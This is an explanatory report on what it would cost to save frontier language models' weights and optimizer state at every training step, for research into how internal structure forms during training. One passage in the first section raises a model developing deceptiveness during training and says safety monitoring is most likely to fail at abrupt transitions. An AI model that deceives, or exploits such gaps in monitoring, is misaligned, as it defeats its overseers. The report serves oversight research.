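# Compute and storage costs of studying how frontier AI models develop during training

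## What is recorded during training, and what sets the price

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets. Training-dynamics interpretability, which many researchers call developmental interpretability, is the study of how a network's internal structure forms as these numbers change. It depends on records that developers normally throw away, and for the largest models those records are enormous.

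### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program draws a batch, a set of text passages from the training data, and runs the model on it. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and the program computes the loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In the simplest scheme, stochastic gradient descent, each weight moves a short distance against its gradient:

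new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Most large runs use an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to compute the weight update. The program then overwrites the old weights, discards the gradient, and draws another batch.

Pretraining repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes post-training as the key stage for shaping a model's behaviour, since developers use it to amplify wanted capabilities and suppress unwanted ones.

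Developers keep very little of this process. They typically save a full checkpoint, which includes the weights and the optimizer's running averages, periodically so that the run can resume after a hardware failure, and they delete most checkpoints as newer ones arrive. They also keep the loss curve and some test scores. A few open projects publish collections of checkpoints, but even these omit the weights at nearly every step, along with the running averages that determined each update. The contribution of each training example is usually not computed separately, because the program averages the gradients across the batch and passes only the average to the optimizer.

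### Why researchers want the discarded record

The loss curve is the only record every developer keeps, but it is a poor guide to what is happening inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that individual abilities can appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly. One explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each useful on a different share of the data, and the sudden improvements add up to a smooth curve.

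The standard example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. They tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which isolates the benefit of more context. That score changed sharply during the window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. They also altered the architecture so that the necessary circuit could form within a single layer, and one-layer models then learned to use context in this way, which they otherwise never do. Changing when and whether the heads form is much better evidence that their formation produced the ability than removing a head from a finished model, which shows only that the finished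 model depends on it.

Some structure also disappears before training ends. In small synthetic experiments that Barez and colleagues review, models developed the ability to learn from context, then came to rely on memorised answers instead while the training loss was still falling. Someone who examined only the last checkpoint would have little reason to suspect that the earlier ability had existed.

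*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) gave developmental interpretability its name and programme in July 2023. It proposed to understand networks one phase transition at a time, where a phase transition is a relatively sudden change in the network's internal organisation. Mechanistic interpretability, the larger neighbouring field, usually tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms in a fully trained model. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares mechanistic interpretability to the anatomy of an adult organism and developmental interpretability to embryology.

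The proposal rests on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe that covers models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. The theory describes a distribution over weight settings, weighted by how well each fits the data seen so far. As data accumulate, the distribution can jump from one kind of solution to another, trading simplicity for accuracy. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes observed in training are such jumps. They conceded that the link was unclear, because a training run follows a single path through weight space rather than a distribution, but argued that the geometry of the loss governs both the path and the distribution. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, later reviewed the post favourably but listed the relation between the idealised theory and actual gradient descent as one of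 the missing pieces. The theory has since produced a measure called the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many directions in weight space the data constrain around a checkpoint.

The motive was AI alignment from the start. In the modest version, developmental methods detect a structural change under way and trace it to a subset of the weights, so that evaluators know when and where to look. In the ambitious version, developers notice something like deceptiveness forming and prevent it or abort the run. John Wentworth, commenting on the proposal, thought it understated its case, because a model changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to extrapolate, so safety monitoring is most likely to fail at the transitions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, reaches a similar conclusion without the theory. If a model is drifting towards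 memorising sensitive content, its developers could change the data before the memorisation sets in.

It is much less clear whether any of this needs a record of every step. The 2023 plan was to watch a set of metrics, detect transitions and create checkpoints around them. When a reader asked whether the method could find the conditions for a transition in advance, Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the new structure, with no need to "rewind" training step by step. The evidence so far is mostly retrospective. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have nearly always analysed a completed mechanism first and then traced it back through whatever checkpoints they had. A complete record is therefore the most the field might want, and nobody has shown that it is necessary.

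Still, researchers can look back only at what was saved during training. If a large run used batches of 50 million tokens from the beginning, the induction-head window would last about 50 steps, and saving a checkpoint every thousand steps would most likely miss it. (Large runs often start with smaller batches, which would spread the window over more steps, and the window may not fall at the same token count in every model.) Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways their programme could fail, two of which affect how often checkpoints need to be saved. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually and no obvious moment at which to save a checkpoint. Or they might occur almost constantly somewhere in the weights, in which case infrequent checkpoints would miss most of them and frequent checkpoints would provide no way to choose which to study.

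The community asking for these records is small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* puts it at 10 to 50 full-time researchers.

### The quantities that set the price

Researchers can record the weights at each step, the optimizer state, and the effect of each batch, and none of these fully substitutes for the others. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next shows how far every weight moved, but under Adam, part of that movement comes from earlier batches through the optimizer's running averages. A researcher needs the optimizer state to separate the new batch's share or to resume training from that point. Even the weights and optimizer state together don't show the effect of each example in a batch, because the examples' effects are averaged.

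Six quantities determine most of the cost. The right-hand column gives their values for a small pretraining run in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the small run |
|---|---|---|
| N | total parameters | 1.42 billion |
| N_a | active parameters, the ones used for each token | 0.36 billion |
| D | training tokens | 26.25 billion |
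| B | tokens per batch | 1.05 million |
| S | number of steps, D/B | 25,034 |
| b | bytes stored per parameter | 2, for weights in a 16-bit format |

N and N_a differ because this is a mixture-of-experts model, as the largest open models now are. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the older Mixtral 8x7B, whose router picks two of eight experts in each layer, so each token passes through about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. Processing a token therefore takes as much arithmetic as in a 13-billion-parameter model, but all 47 billion parameters have to be held in memory.

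Training takes roughly 6·N_a·D arithmetic operations, where N_a is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass, which produces a prediction, does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. The backward pass takes about four more operations, for a total of six, because it computes gradients both for the weights and for the signals between layers. The rule ignores some work, notably the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for estimating costs. For the small run it gives 5.7 × 10^19 operations, while the paper's estimate is about 6.0 × 10^19. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model of that name, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations.

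A record of training can be expensive in three separate ways.

Storage is the simplest quantity to calculate. A weights-only checkpoint takes N·b bytes, where N is the number of parameters and b is the bytes per parameter. Keeping one from each of S training steps takes N·b·S bytes. In the small run, each checkpoint takes 2.84 gigabytes, and keeping all of them takes about 71 terabytes.

The number of bytes written per second matters even if the data is kept for only an hour. With a checkpoint at every step, the rate is N·b divided by the duration of a step. If the small run completed one step per second, it would write 2.84 gigabytes per second, and a slower storage system would leave expensive processors idle.

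Measurements that training itself does not need require extra computation. Running the model forward on a held-out sample as large as the batch takes 2·N_a·B operations, a third of what the training step takes. Doing this at every step and keeping only the score would increase the run's computation by a third and require almost no storage.

Checkpoint size scales with N and training computation with N_a, so mixture-of-experts designs have made checkpoints larger relative to the computation used in training. Larger batches reduce the number of checkpoints needed to record every step, because the same data takes fewer steps. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports pretraining experiments that ramp up to final batches of 50 and 75 million tokens. It finds that models trained with the newer optimizer Muon continue to improve as batches grow, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of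 Adam, do not. At 50 million tokens per batch, a run as long as Kimi K2's would take 310,000 steps. Each step would combine some 12,000 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the checkpoints would show the effects of the data in less detail.

### Frontier scale in late 2026

The largest openly documented model is Kimi K3. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active, with 16 of 896 experts selected per token. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Until then, the largest Chinese models were LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

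Later open releases have been smaller. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. The 375B-A23B model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) is smaller still, but it beats one of the closed GPT-5.6 models on a benchmark of tool use. A smaller model can therefore reach frontier performance on a given task while needing less storage, which depends on size rather than performance.

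| Model | Total parameters (N) | Active parameters (N_a) | N/N_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |
| 375B-A23B (November 2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |

A model's download size can understate the size of its pretraining checkpoints. Moonshot AI distributes K3 at about four bits per weight, a format it introduced only during fine-tuning. A 16-bit checkpoint from pretraining would take up 5.6 terabytes, nearly four times as much as the four-bit weights.

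Parameter counts for closed models are mostly guesswork. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that Musk gave a figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5. A forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates about 10 trillion for the largest models of 2026, based on the memory and bandwidth of the available hardware.

Bojie Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, tried to estimate the sizes of closed models from their answers to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Li fitted the scores of 89 open models to their known parameter counts, then used the fitted line to estimate the closed models' sizes. The idea is reasonable, since obscure facts take up room in the weights, and among mixture-of-experts models the scores followed total parameters better than active ones. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.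 But *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a reanalysis by two readers, found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores and changed the slope of the line. It also found that some questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though the readers decline to defend that figure as the true size. Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion depending on the settings, and agreed that the method cannot yet size closed models reliably.

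K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters is a firm figure, and 10 trillion is plausible for a large closed model, which would make each of that model's checkpoints about 3.6 times as big as K3's. Estimates of training compute do little to narrow the range of possible model sizes. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* gives a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, or about fifty times the figure for Kimi K2. Under the 6·N_a·D rule, that estimate constrains the product of active parameters (N_a) and training tokens (D), but not total parameters (N). A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model with thirty times as many total parameters could both fit it.

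## Saving the whole model at every step

Stepwise checkpointing means saving the model after every training step and keeping every copy. Researchers could then compare any two points in a run, or trace an abrupt change back to the step where it began.

### How storage scales with training

Since a run takes D/B steps, a weights-only record of all of them takes up

b · N · D / B bytes.

Dividing this by the 6·N_a·D operations that training takes removes D and leaves

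b · N / (6 · N_a · B) bytes per operation.

In a dense model N and N_a are equal, so they also cancel, leaving b/(6·B). A dense model with ten times the parameters produces checkpoints ten times the size, but each token also takes ten times the computation. At a fixed batch size, the ratio of storage to training computation is therefore the same for dense models of any size. Training on more data doesn't change the ratio either, because each extra step adds one checkpoint and one step's worth of computation.

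Larger batches lower the ratio, and mixture-of-experts designs raise it. Published runs differ greatly in both. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters, trained with small batches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, whose batches grew to 94.4 million tokens. The table compares these two runs with the small run from the previous section and two large runs, Meta's Llama 3 405B and Microsoft's MAI-Base-1. The totals include only weights, at two bytes per parameter. A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes (TB), and an exabyte (EB) is a thousand petabytes.

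| Run | N/N_a | Tokens per batch | Steps | Weights at every step | Bytes per billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mixture-of-experts run | 3.9 | 1.05 million | 25,034 | 71 TB | 1,250 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 11 | 4.2 million, then 8.4 million | 2 million | 128 PB | 680 |
| Llama 3 405B | 1 | 4, 8, then 16 million | 1.15 million | 935 PB | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 | at least 1,120 PB | at least 115 |
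| MAI-Base-1 | 28 | 134 million | 224,000 | 431 PB | 69 |

The LLM-jp-4 model has a thirtieth of MAI-Base-1's parameters and took about a thirtieth of the computation to train. But its training involved two million updates, so saving its weights after every update would take 30% as much space as doing the same for MAI-Base-1. Relative to the cost of training, saving every step is most expensive for small models trained with small batches. It looks affordable for them only because the absolute amounts are small.

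Batches have been growing. Llama 3 reached 16 million tokens per batch in 2024, while *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a fixed batch of 100.6 million tokens. That run still took about 447,000 steps because it used 45 trillion tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models can tolerate large batches partly because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* notes that if a router picks k of E experts for each token and spreads the tokens evenly, each expert trains on about B·k/E tokens per step, where B is the batch size in tokens. MAI-Base-1 uses 8 of 512 experts, so each expert gets about 2.1 million of the 134 million tokens. If developers raised the batch size just enough to keep the number of tokens per expert constant, they would roughly cancel the extra storage needed for more experts. But the layers that every token passes through still process the whole batch,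 which limits how large it can grow. MAI-Base-1's batch is about eight times Llama 3's largest, but its ratio of total to active parameters is 28 times higher, so it would need nearly three times as much storage per operation as Llama 3.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 and published more about the run than most developers have since. The company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The batch began at 4 million tokens, doubled to 8 million after 252 million tokens, and doubled again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. The steps add up as follows:

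- 63 steps at 4 million tokens
- about 359,000 steps at 8 million tokens
- about 796,000 steps at 16 million tokens

Training takes about 1.15 million steps in total. The period before the last doubling of the batch size covers 18% of the tokens but 31% of the steps, so saving the model at every step takes more storage per token early in training than later.

A weights-only checkpoint at two bytes per parameter takes 810 gigabytes. Keeping one from every step takes 935 petabytes.

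Full checkpoints are about six times larger than the two-byte weights alone. With the Adam optimizer, they normally hold a four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. Measured sizes are slightly higher. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a South Korean training cluster, found that checkpoints of a 102-billion-parameter model took up 1,295 gigabytes, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 gigabytes of two-byte weights and 148 gigabytes of optimizer data for a 13-billion-parameter model. Its checkpoints store the two-byte weights separately, although rounding the four-byte copy would recover them. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of Llama 3 405B takes 4.86 terabytes, and saving one at every step would take 5.6 exabytes.

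The write rate depends on how long the run lasted. Meta reports that training Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, at roughly 400 trillion per second on each processor. At that speed, 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors would need about 67 days of uninterrupted work, or an average of five seconds per step. The 54 days often given for the run, including by Lablup, is the length of a window of pretraining in which Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions. With five-second steps, saving the weights at every step would mean writing 161 gigabytes per second, or 968 gigabytes per second for full checkpoints. During the stretch with 8-million-token batches, steps on the same number of processors would take about three seconds, and full checkpoints would require writing about 1.6 terabytes per second.

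Meta had a storage system that could write that fast. Its report describes 240 petabytes of flash storage with a sustained throughput of 2 terabytes per second and a peak of 7. But the system was much too small to keep all the checkpoints. Even if it had started empty and stored nothing else, weights-only checkpoints would have filled it in 17 days and full checkpoints in three.

### MAI-Base-1

MAI-Base-1 is unusually well documented for a recent model of about a trillion parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion total parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Pretraining used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 processors and 30 trillion tokens. At a constant batch size of 134 million tokens, that is about 224,000 steps.

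*MAI-1*, a set of notes on Microsoft's models, uses the company's figures for lost time to calculate that training took about 510 hours, 459 of them productive. Each step therefore took about 7.4 seconds.

| | Llama 3 405B | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only checkpoint | 0.81 TB | 1.92 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 4.86 TB | 11.5 TB |
| Steps | 1.15 million | 224,000 |
| Weights at every step | 935 PB | 431 PB |
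| Full checkpoint at every step | 5.6 EB | 2.6 EB |
| Average time per step | 5.0 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Write rate, weights only | 161 GB/s | 261 GB/s |
| Write rate, full checkpoints | 968 GB/s | 1,560 GB/s |

Saving MAI-Base-1 at every step would take less than half the space needed for Llama 3 405B, because it trained for only a fifth as many steps, even though it has more than twice the parameters and trained on nearly twice the data. After pretraining, Microsoft trained the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens at the same batch size, a stage it calls mid-training. Saving every step of that stage as well would add about 12% to the storage.

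Checkpoints that store two bytes per weight may be too coarse to show what a single step changed. The model computes mostly with two-byte weights, but the optimizer updates a more precise four-byte copy. By default, Microsoft drew the initial weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Near that value, the two-byte format can represent only numbers about 0.00012 apart. By the end of pretraining the learning rate had fallen to 0.00002, and AdamW seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. Many weights would therefore appear unchanged over consecutive checkpoints and then jump. More of the movement would be visible earlier in the run, when the learning rate peaked at 0.0002. Saving the four-byte copy instead would solve this, but would double the weights-only total to 862 petabytes.

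The scaling rule also applies to larger models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and almost the same N/N_a ratio as MAI-Base-1. If a model of that size were trained on 30 trillion tokens with MAI-Base-1's batch size, saving its weights at every step would take 1.25 exabytes, nearly three times as much as for MAI-Base-1. Training would also take three times as much computation, so storage would make up about the same share of the budget.

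### Writing the copies

Training systems normally save a checkpoint in two stages. Each processor first copies its share of the model from its fast memory to the main memory of its machine, and the machine then writes the data over a network to shared storage. Training has to wait for the first stage only if the copying is unfinished when the weights are due to change.

*GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies the copy into main memory as the main bottleneck for frequent saves. In its example, copying a 16-gigabyte checkpoint takes more than a second over an older type of connection that moves about 12 gigabytes per second. The problem is smaller in very large runs because the developer spreads the model over thousands of processors. If MAI-Base-1's processors shared a full checkpoint evenly, each would hold 1.4 gigabytes, which would take about 0.12 seconds to copy over the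 same connection, less than 2% of a step.

The copying can also happen during the computation. Maurya and colleagues point out that the weights and optimizer state change only in the brief update at the end of each step. Their system copies them in the background during the forward and backward passes, which take up most of the step. In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters with 256 processors, it saved checkpoints up to four times as fast as existing tools. Part of the gain came from directly writing data that a standard saving routine spent about 22% of its time repackaging.

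The slower stage is usually the write to shared storage. Lablup recorded 523 saves over 55 days on a cluster with 60 training machines, each containing eight processors. A save took an estimated 18 seconds during the main phase of pretraining, and 30 to 32 seconds in the later phases, when the model trained on longer passages. Average throughput during saves was 40 gigabytes per second, only 16% of the storage system's rated maximum of 250. (The monitoring system took readings every 30 seconds, which probably understates the speed of such short bursts.)

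Most of the delay came from congestion. In nearly nine out of ten saves that Lablup examined, at least 50 machines tried to write at once. The average write request took two seconds and spent 93% of that time waiting in a queue. The operators also found a separate storage bottleneck with 60 machines that had not appeared in tests with two to four, so small trials are a poor guide to whether a large run could save at every step.

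At 40 gigabytes per second, a full checkpoint of MAI-Base-1 would take nearly five minutes to write, or 39 training steps. At the rated 250 gigabytes per second, it would still take as long as six steps. A weights-only checkpoint at the rated speed would take 7.7 seconds, slightly longer than one step. But a company training a model of that size would have a much larger storage system than Lablup's partners had for 480 processors. If Meta's system had delivered only 16% of its sustained rating, it would have written 320 gigabytes per second, which is enough to save the weights of either model at every step but well short of what full checkpoints need.

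If storage fell behind, training would probably continue, but the record would be missing some steps. Microsoft's software copies each checkpoint to main memory, and a separate process writes it to cloud storage in the same data centre while training continues. The software allows only one checkpoint to be in progress and starts the next as soon as that one is complete, so with a save due at every step, it would skip steps whenever storage was too slow.

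*MAI-1* gives Microsoft's estimate that slowdowns from checkpointing, network problems, memory pressure and failing hardware took up 18 hours of the run, or 3.5% of the total. Checkpointing caused an unknown part of that loss. Saving far more often could increase it, since equipment that now handles occasional bursts would be under constant load.

### Saving at every step for fault recovery

Some developers already save at every step to limit how much training they have to repeat after a hardware failure, since a run resumes from its latest checkpoint. At Llama 3's scale, training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

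Frequent saves reduce the lost work but take time themselves. The usual way to balance the two is a formula that Zhang and colleagues derive from the average cost of each:

best interval = √(2 × time lost per save × average time between failures)

In one phase on Lablup's cluster, failures came about 56 hours apart and a save took 18 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes, but the operators saved every two and a quarter hours. In the last phase they shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, and the share of time spent saving and repeating work came within 0.1 percentage points of the theoretical minimum.

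The formula can also be solved for the longest delay per save at which saving at every step is justified. With steps of five seconds and failures every three hours, that delay is about a millisecond. Very few storage systems could meet that limit if training had to wait for them. But a system that does nearly all of the copying while computation continues can meet it, and fault recovery alone then justifies saving at every step.

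Gemini, a 2023 system from researchers at Rice University and Amazon (unrelated to Google's models of the same name), keeps checkpoints in the main memory of the training machines, with duplicates on other machines in case one fails. Its developers reported that they could save at every step without slowing the run. In 2025, ByteDance described ByteRobust, a production system that also saves at every step. In tests of Gemini cited by Maurya and colleagues, a 9.4-gigabyte share of a 100-billion-parameter model took about three seconds to save. At the same speed, one processor's share of MAI-Base-1 would take less than half a second.

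Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the delay by spreading each save over several steps. They divide the checkpoint into parts and copy one part during each step. Because the weights change between copies, the system also copies the gradients and uses them to bring every part up to date. This cut interruptions by up to 86.7% compared with the best earlier method and raised training speed by 4.8%. The method is less useful for saving at every step, because there are no steps between saves to spread the copying over.

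All of these systems help with writing checkpoints, but the recovery systems don't keep most of what they write. Recovery needs only the latest complete checkpoint, so Gemini and ByteRobust overwrite older ones. Main memory also has little room for them. The machines in Lablup's training runs had about 132 terabytes of memory in total, enough for roughly a hundred full checkpoints of the 102-billion-parameter model if it had held nothing else.

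The operators of Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint every one to three hours. Over the 55 days, their 523 saves wrote about 677 terabytes, but total storage use grew by only about 510 terabytes, so they must have deleted some files. Their whole storage system, at about 2,250 terabytes, could hold 195 full checkpoints of MAI-Base-1. Saving one at every step would fill it in 24 minutes of training.

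### Paying to keep them

For years, Amazon's list price for storing large amounts of data has been about $21 per terabyte per month if customers can read the data at any time, and about $1 if it is in archives that take hours to retrieve. Large customers usually negotiate discounts. The table uses assumed prices of $20 per terabyte per month for immediately readable storage, $2 per hour for an H100 and $4 per hour for a GB200. These are round figures for comparison, and changing any of them would change the results in proportion.

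| | Llama 3 405B | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 30.8 million hours | 4.2 million hours |
| Cost of that time | $62 million | $17 million |
| Keeping weights from every step | $19 million a month | $8.6 million a month |
| Keeping full checkpoints from every step | $112 million a month | $52 million a month |

The Llama 3 figure is the total Meta published, and the MAI-Base-1 figure covers only pretraining. Neither includes staff, data, failed experiments or the smaller models developers train to plan a large run, so the full cost of developing each model was higher.

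After about two months, storing MAI-Base-1's weights from every step would have cost as much as training the model. Storing full checkpoints would reach that cost after ten days. For Llama 3, this would take a little over three months for weights and about 17 days for full checkpoints.

Writing the checkpoints costs much less than storing them. Suppose that saving at every step slowed MAI-Base-1's training by 5%, more than the company's combined estimate for checkpointing, network trouble, memory pressure and hardware faults. The extra processor time would cost about $0.8 million, a tenth of the cost of storing the weights alone for the first month. Building a faster storage system would add to that, but Meta's 2024 system was already nominally fast enough. Storage capacity limits a step-by-step record before bandwidth does, and bandwidth becomes a serious obstacle mainly for full checkpoints.

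Archival storage brings the monthly cost down to $0.4 million for MAI-Base-1's weights and $2.6 million for its full checkpoints. Over five years, storing the weights alone would cost $26 million, more than the original training run. A company could also buy its own disks, but it would need about 14,400 hard disks of 30 terabytes each for the weights, or about 86,000 for the full checkpoints, before making spare copies. If disks cost $20 per terabyte, buying enough for the weights would cost as much as one month of readable cloud storage, though the company would also need servers, power, replacements and people to run them.

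Reading the whole record would also be slow. When sessions restarted on Lablup's cluster, the machines read data at an average of 151 gigabytes per second. At that speed, reading the weights from every step of MAI-Base-1's pretraining once would take 33 days, compared with 21 days for the pretraining itself. In practice, researchers would read only selected steps or parts of the network, and most of the data they had paid to store would go unread.

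The cost of storage relative to training depends little on scale. The small run from the previous section produces 71 terabytes, which would cost about $1,400 a month to keep. At Llama 3's speed per processor, its training would take about 40 hours on a single H100 and cost about $80. A university group might well pay $1,400 for a complete record of a small model, but it would spend far more on storage than on training.

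Epoch AI speculatively estimated that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations. That much training would cost roughly $250 million to $400 million at the cost per operation of the two runs above. If the model had MAI-Base-1's batch size and ratio of total to active parameters, its weights from every step would occupy about 10 exabytes and cost about $200 million a month to store. A batch ten times as large would reduce this to about one exabyte and $20 million a month, but the change between consecutive checkpoints would then combine the effects of more than a billion tokens.

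## Logging the optimizer's state and replaying training

Most of a full checkpoint is optimizer state, which shows how the optimizer produced each update and lets training restart from the saved step. A developer that keeps a few hundred full checkpoints can therefore recompute the steps between them on request instead of paying to store every step.

### Adam's state, byte by byte

At each step, Adam uses the gradient of the batch to update its two running averages for every parameter, called the first moment (m) and the second moment (v):

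new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × gradient

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t the optimizer divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then moves the weight, using the corrected values:

new weight = old weight − α × m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks most weights by a small fraction at every step. Dividing by √v makes a weight with small but consistent gradients move about as far as one with large, consistent gradients.

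Training normally keeps four numbers for each parameter:

| Value | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working weight, used in the forward and backward passes | 2 |
| Full-precision master copy of the weight | 4 |
| First moment | 4 |
| Second moment | 4 |

A full checkpoint needs only the last three, so the two moments make up two-thirds of its 12 bytes per parameter.

Developers can shrink this state in several ways. The 8-bit optimizers that Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2021 store each moment in one byte and keep a shared scale for each block of values. DeepSeek was more cautious with its V3 model in 2024, storing each moment in two bytes and keeping the four-byte master copy of the weights.

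Muon drops the second moment. It keeps one running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and adjusts it so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using Muon for most of the model and AdamW for the rest, mainly the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights. Those parts add little to the total size of the optimizer state. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the embeddings and output layer at about 0.2% of a trillion-parameter model.

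| Optimizer | Master copy | Moments | Full checkpoint | For a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, four-byte moments | 4 bytes | 8 bytes | 12 bytes | 12 TB |
| AdamW, two-byte moments | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 TB |
| Muon, four-byte average | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 TB |
| AdamW, 8-bit moments | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 TB |

Measured checkpoints match the Muon row. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, trained a 125-billion-parameter model with Muon and saved full checkpoints of 923 gigabytes each, about four times the size of the two-byte weights. With Adam, the ratio would have been about six. With 8-bit moments, a full checkpoint is still three times the size of the two-byte weights, because the master copy of the weights alone is twice their size.

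### What the state shows

Two consecutive values of the first moment are enough to recover the gradient of the batch between them:

gradient = (new m − β₁ × old m) / (1 − β₁)

With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the newest batch supplies only a tenth of the first moment, so the difference between two consecutive checkpoints mostly reflects data from earlier steps. (If the optimizer scales down unusually large gradients before using them, as most do, the formula gives the scaled-down version.)

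The optimizer's state also reflects mainly recent batches. With β₂ = 0.95, a batch from 90 steps ago contributes about 1% as much to the second moment as the newest batch, so saving the moments every thousand steps would provide good evidence about only a small share of the batches.

Muon makes it even harder to infer the gradients from the weights alone. DeepSeek's version rescales every update matrix to a fixed average size, so the learning rate determines how far each weight matrix moves. The running average of the gradients still records which directions they favoured and how strongly, but the update Muon computes from it doesn't preserve this information.

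Adam's second moment also gives a rough estimate of curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as a weight changes. The estimate relies on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. In one version of this matrix, the empirical Fisher, each diagonal entry is a parameter's squared gradient averaged over individual examples. Adam's second moment is similar, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes reusing it instead of computing the diagonal separately.

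*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) lists three reasons the estimate is rough. Adam keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which ignores interactions between parameters. It uses the tokens that came next in the data, while the true Fisher matrix uses tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Its running average also lags behind the current weights. This lag matters because each batch in the average reflects the curvature at a different past setting of the weights, as *Studying K-FAC Heuristics by Viewing Adam through a Second-Order Lens* (2023) explains.

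Batch size adds another distortion. Suppose the gradients of single examples have mean μ and variance σ². The Fisher diagonal is then μ² + σ², but Adam squares the average over a batch of n examples, which gives about μ² + σ²/n. As n grows, only the second term shrinks, so parameters whose gradients consistently point the same way look more sharply curved relative to others than they are. The second moment is probably good enough to find the parts of a network where sensitivity is changing, but it is a poor guide to the shape of the loss around a checkpoint. Models trained with Muon have no second moment for most of their weights.

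### Cheaper logs of the optimizer

Recording a few statistics for each layer takes very little space. Useful ones include the sizes of the weights, gradient and update, and the angle between successive updates. A random projection is more informative. It multiplies the update by a fixed random matrix to produce a short list of numbers that approximately preserves the lengths of updates and the angles between them.

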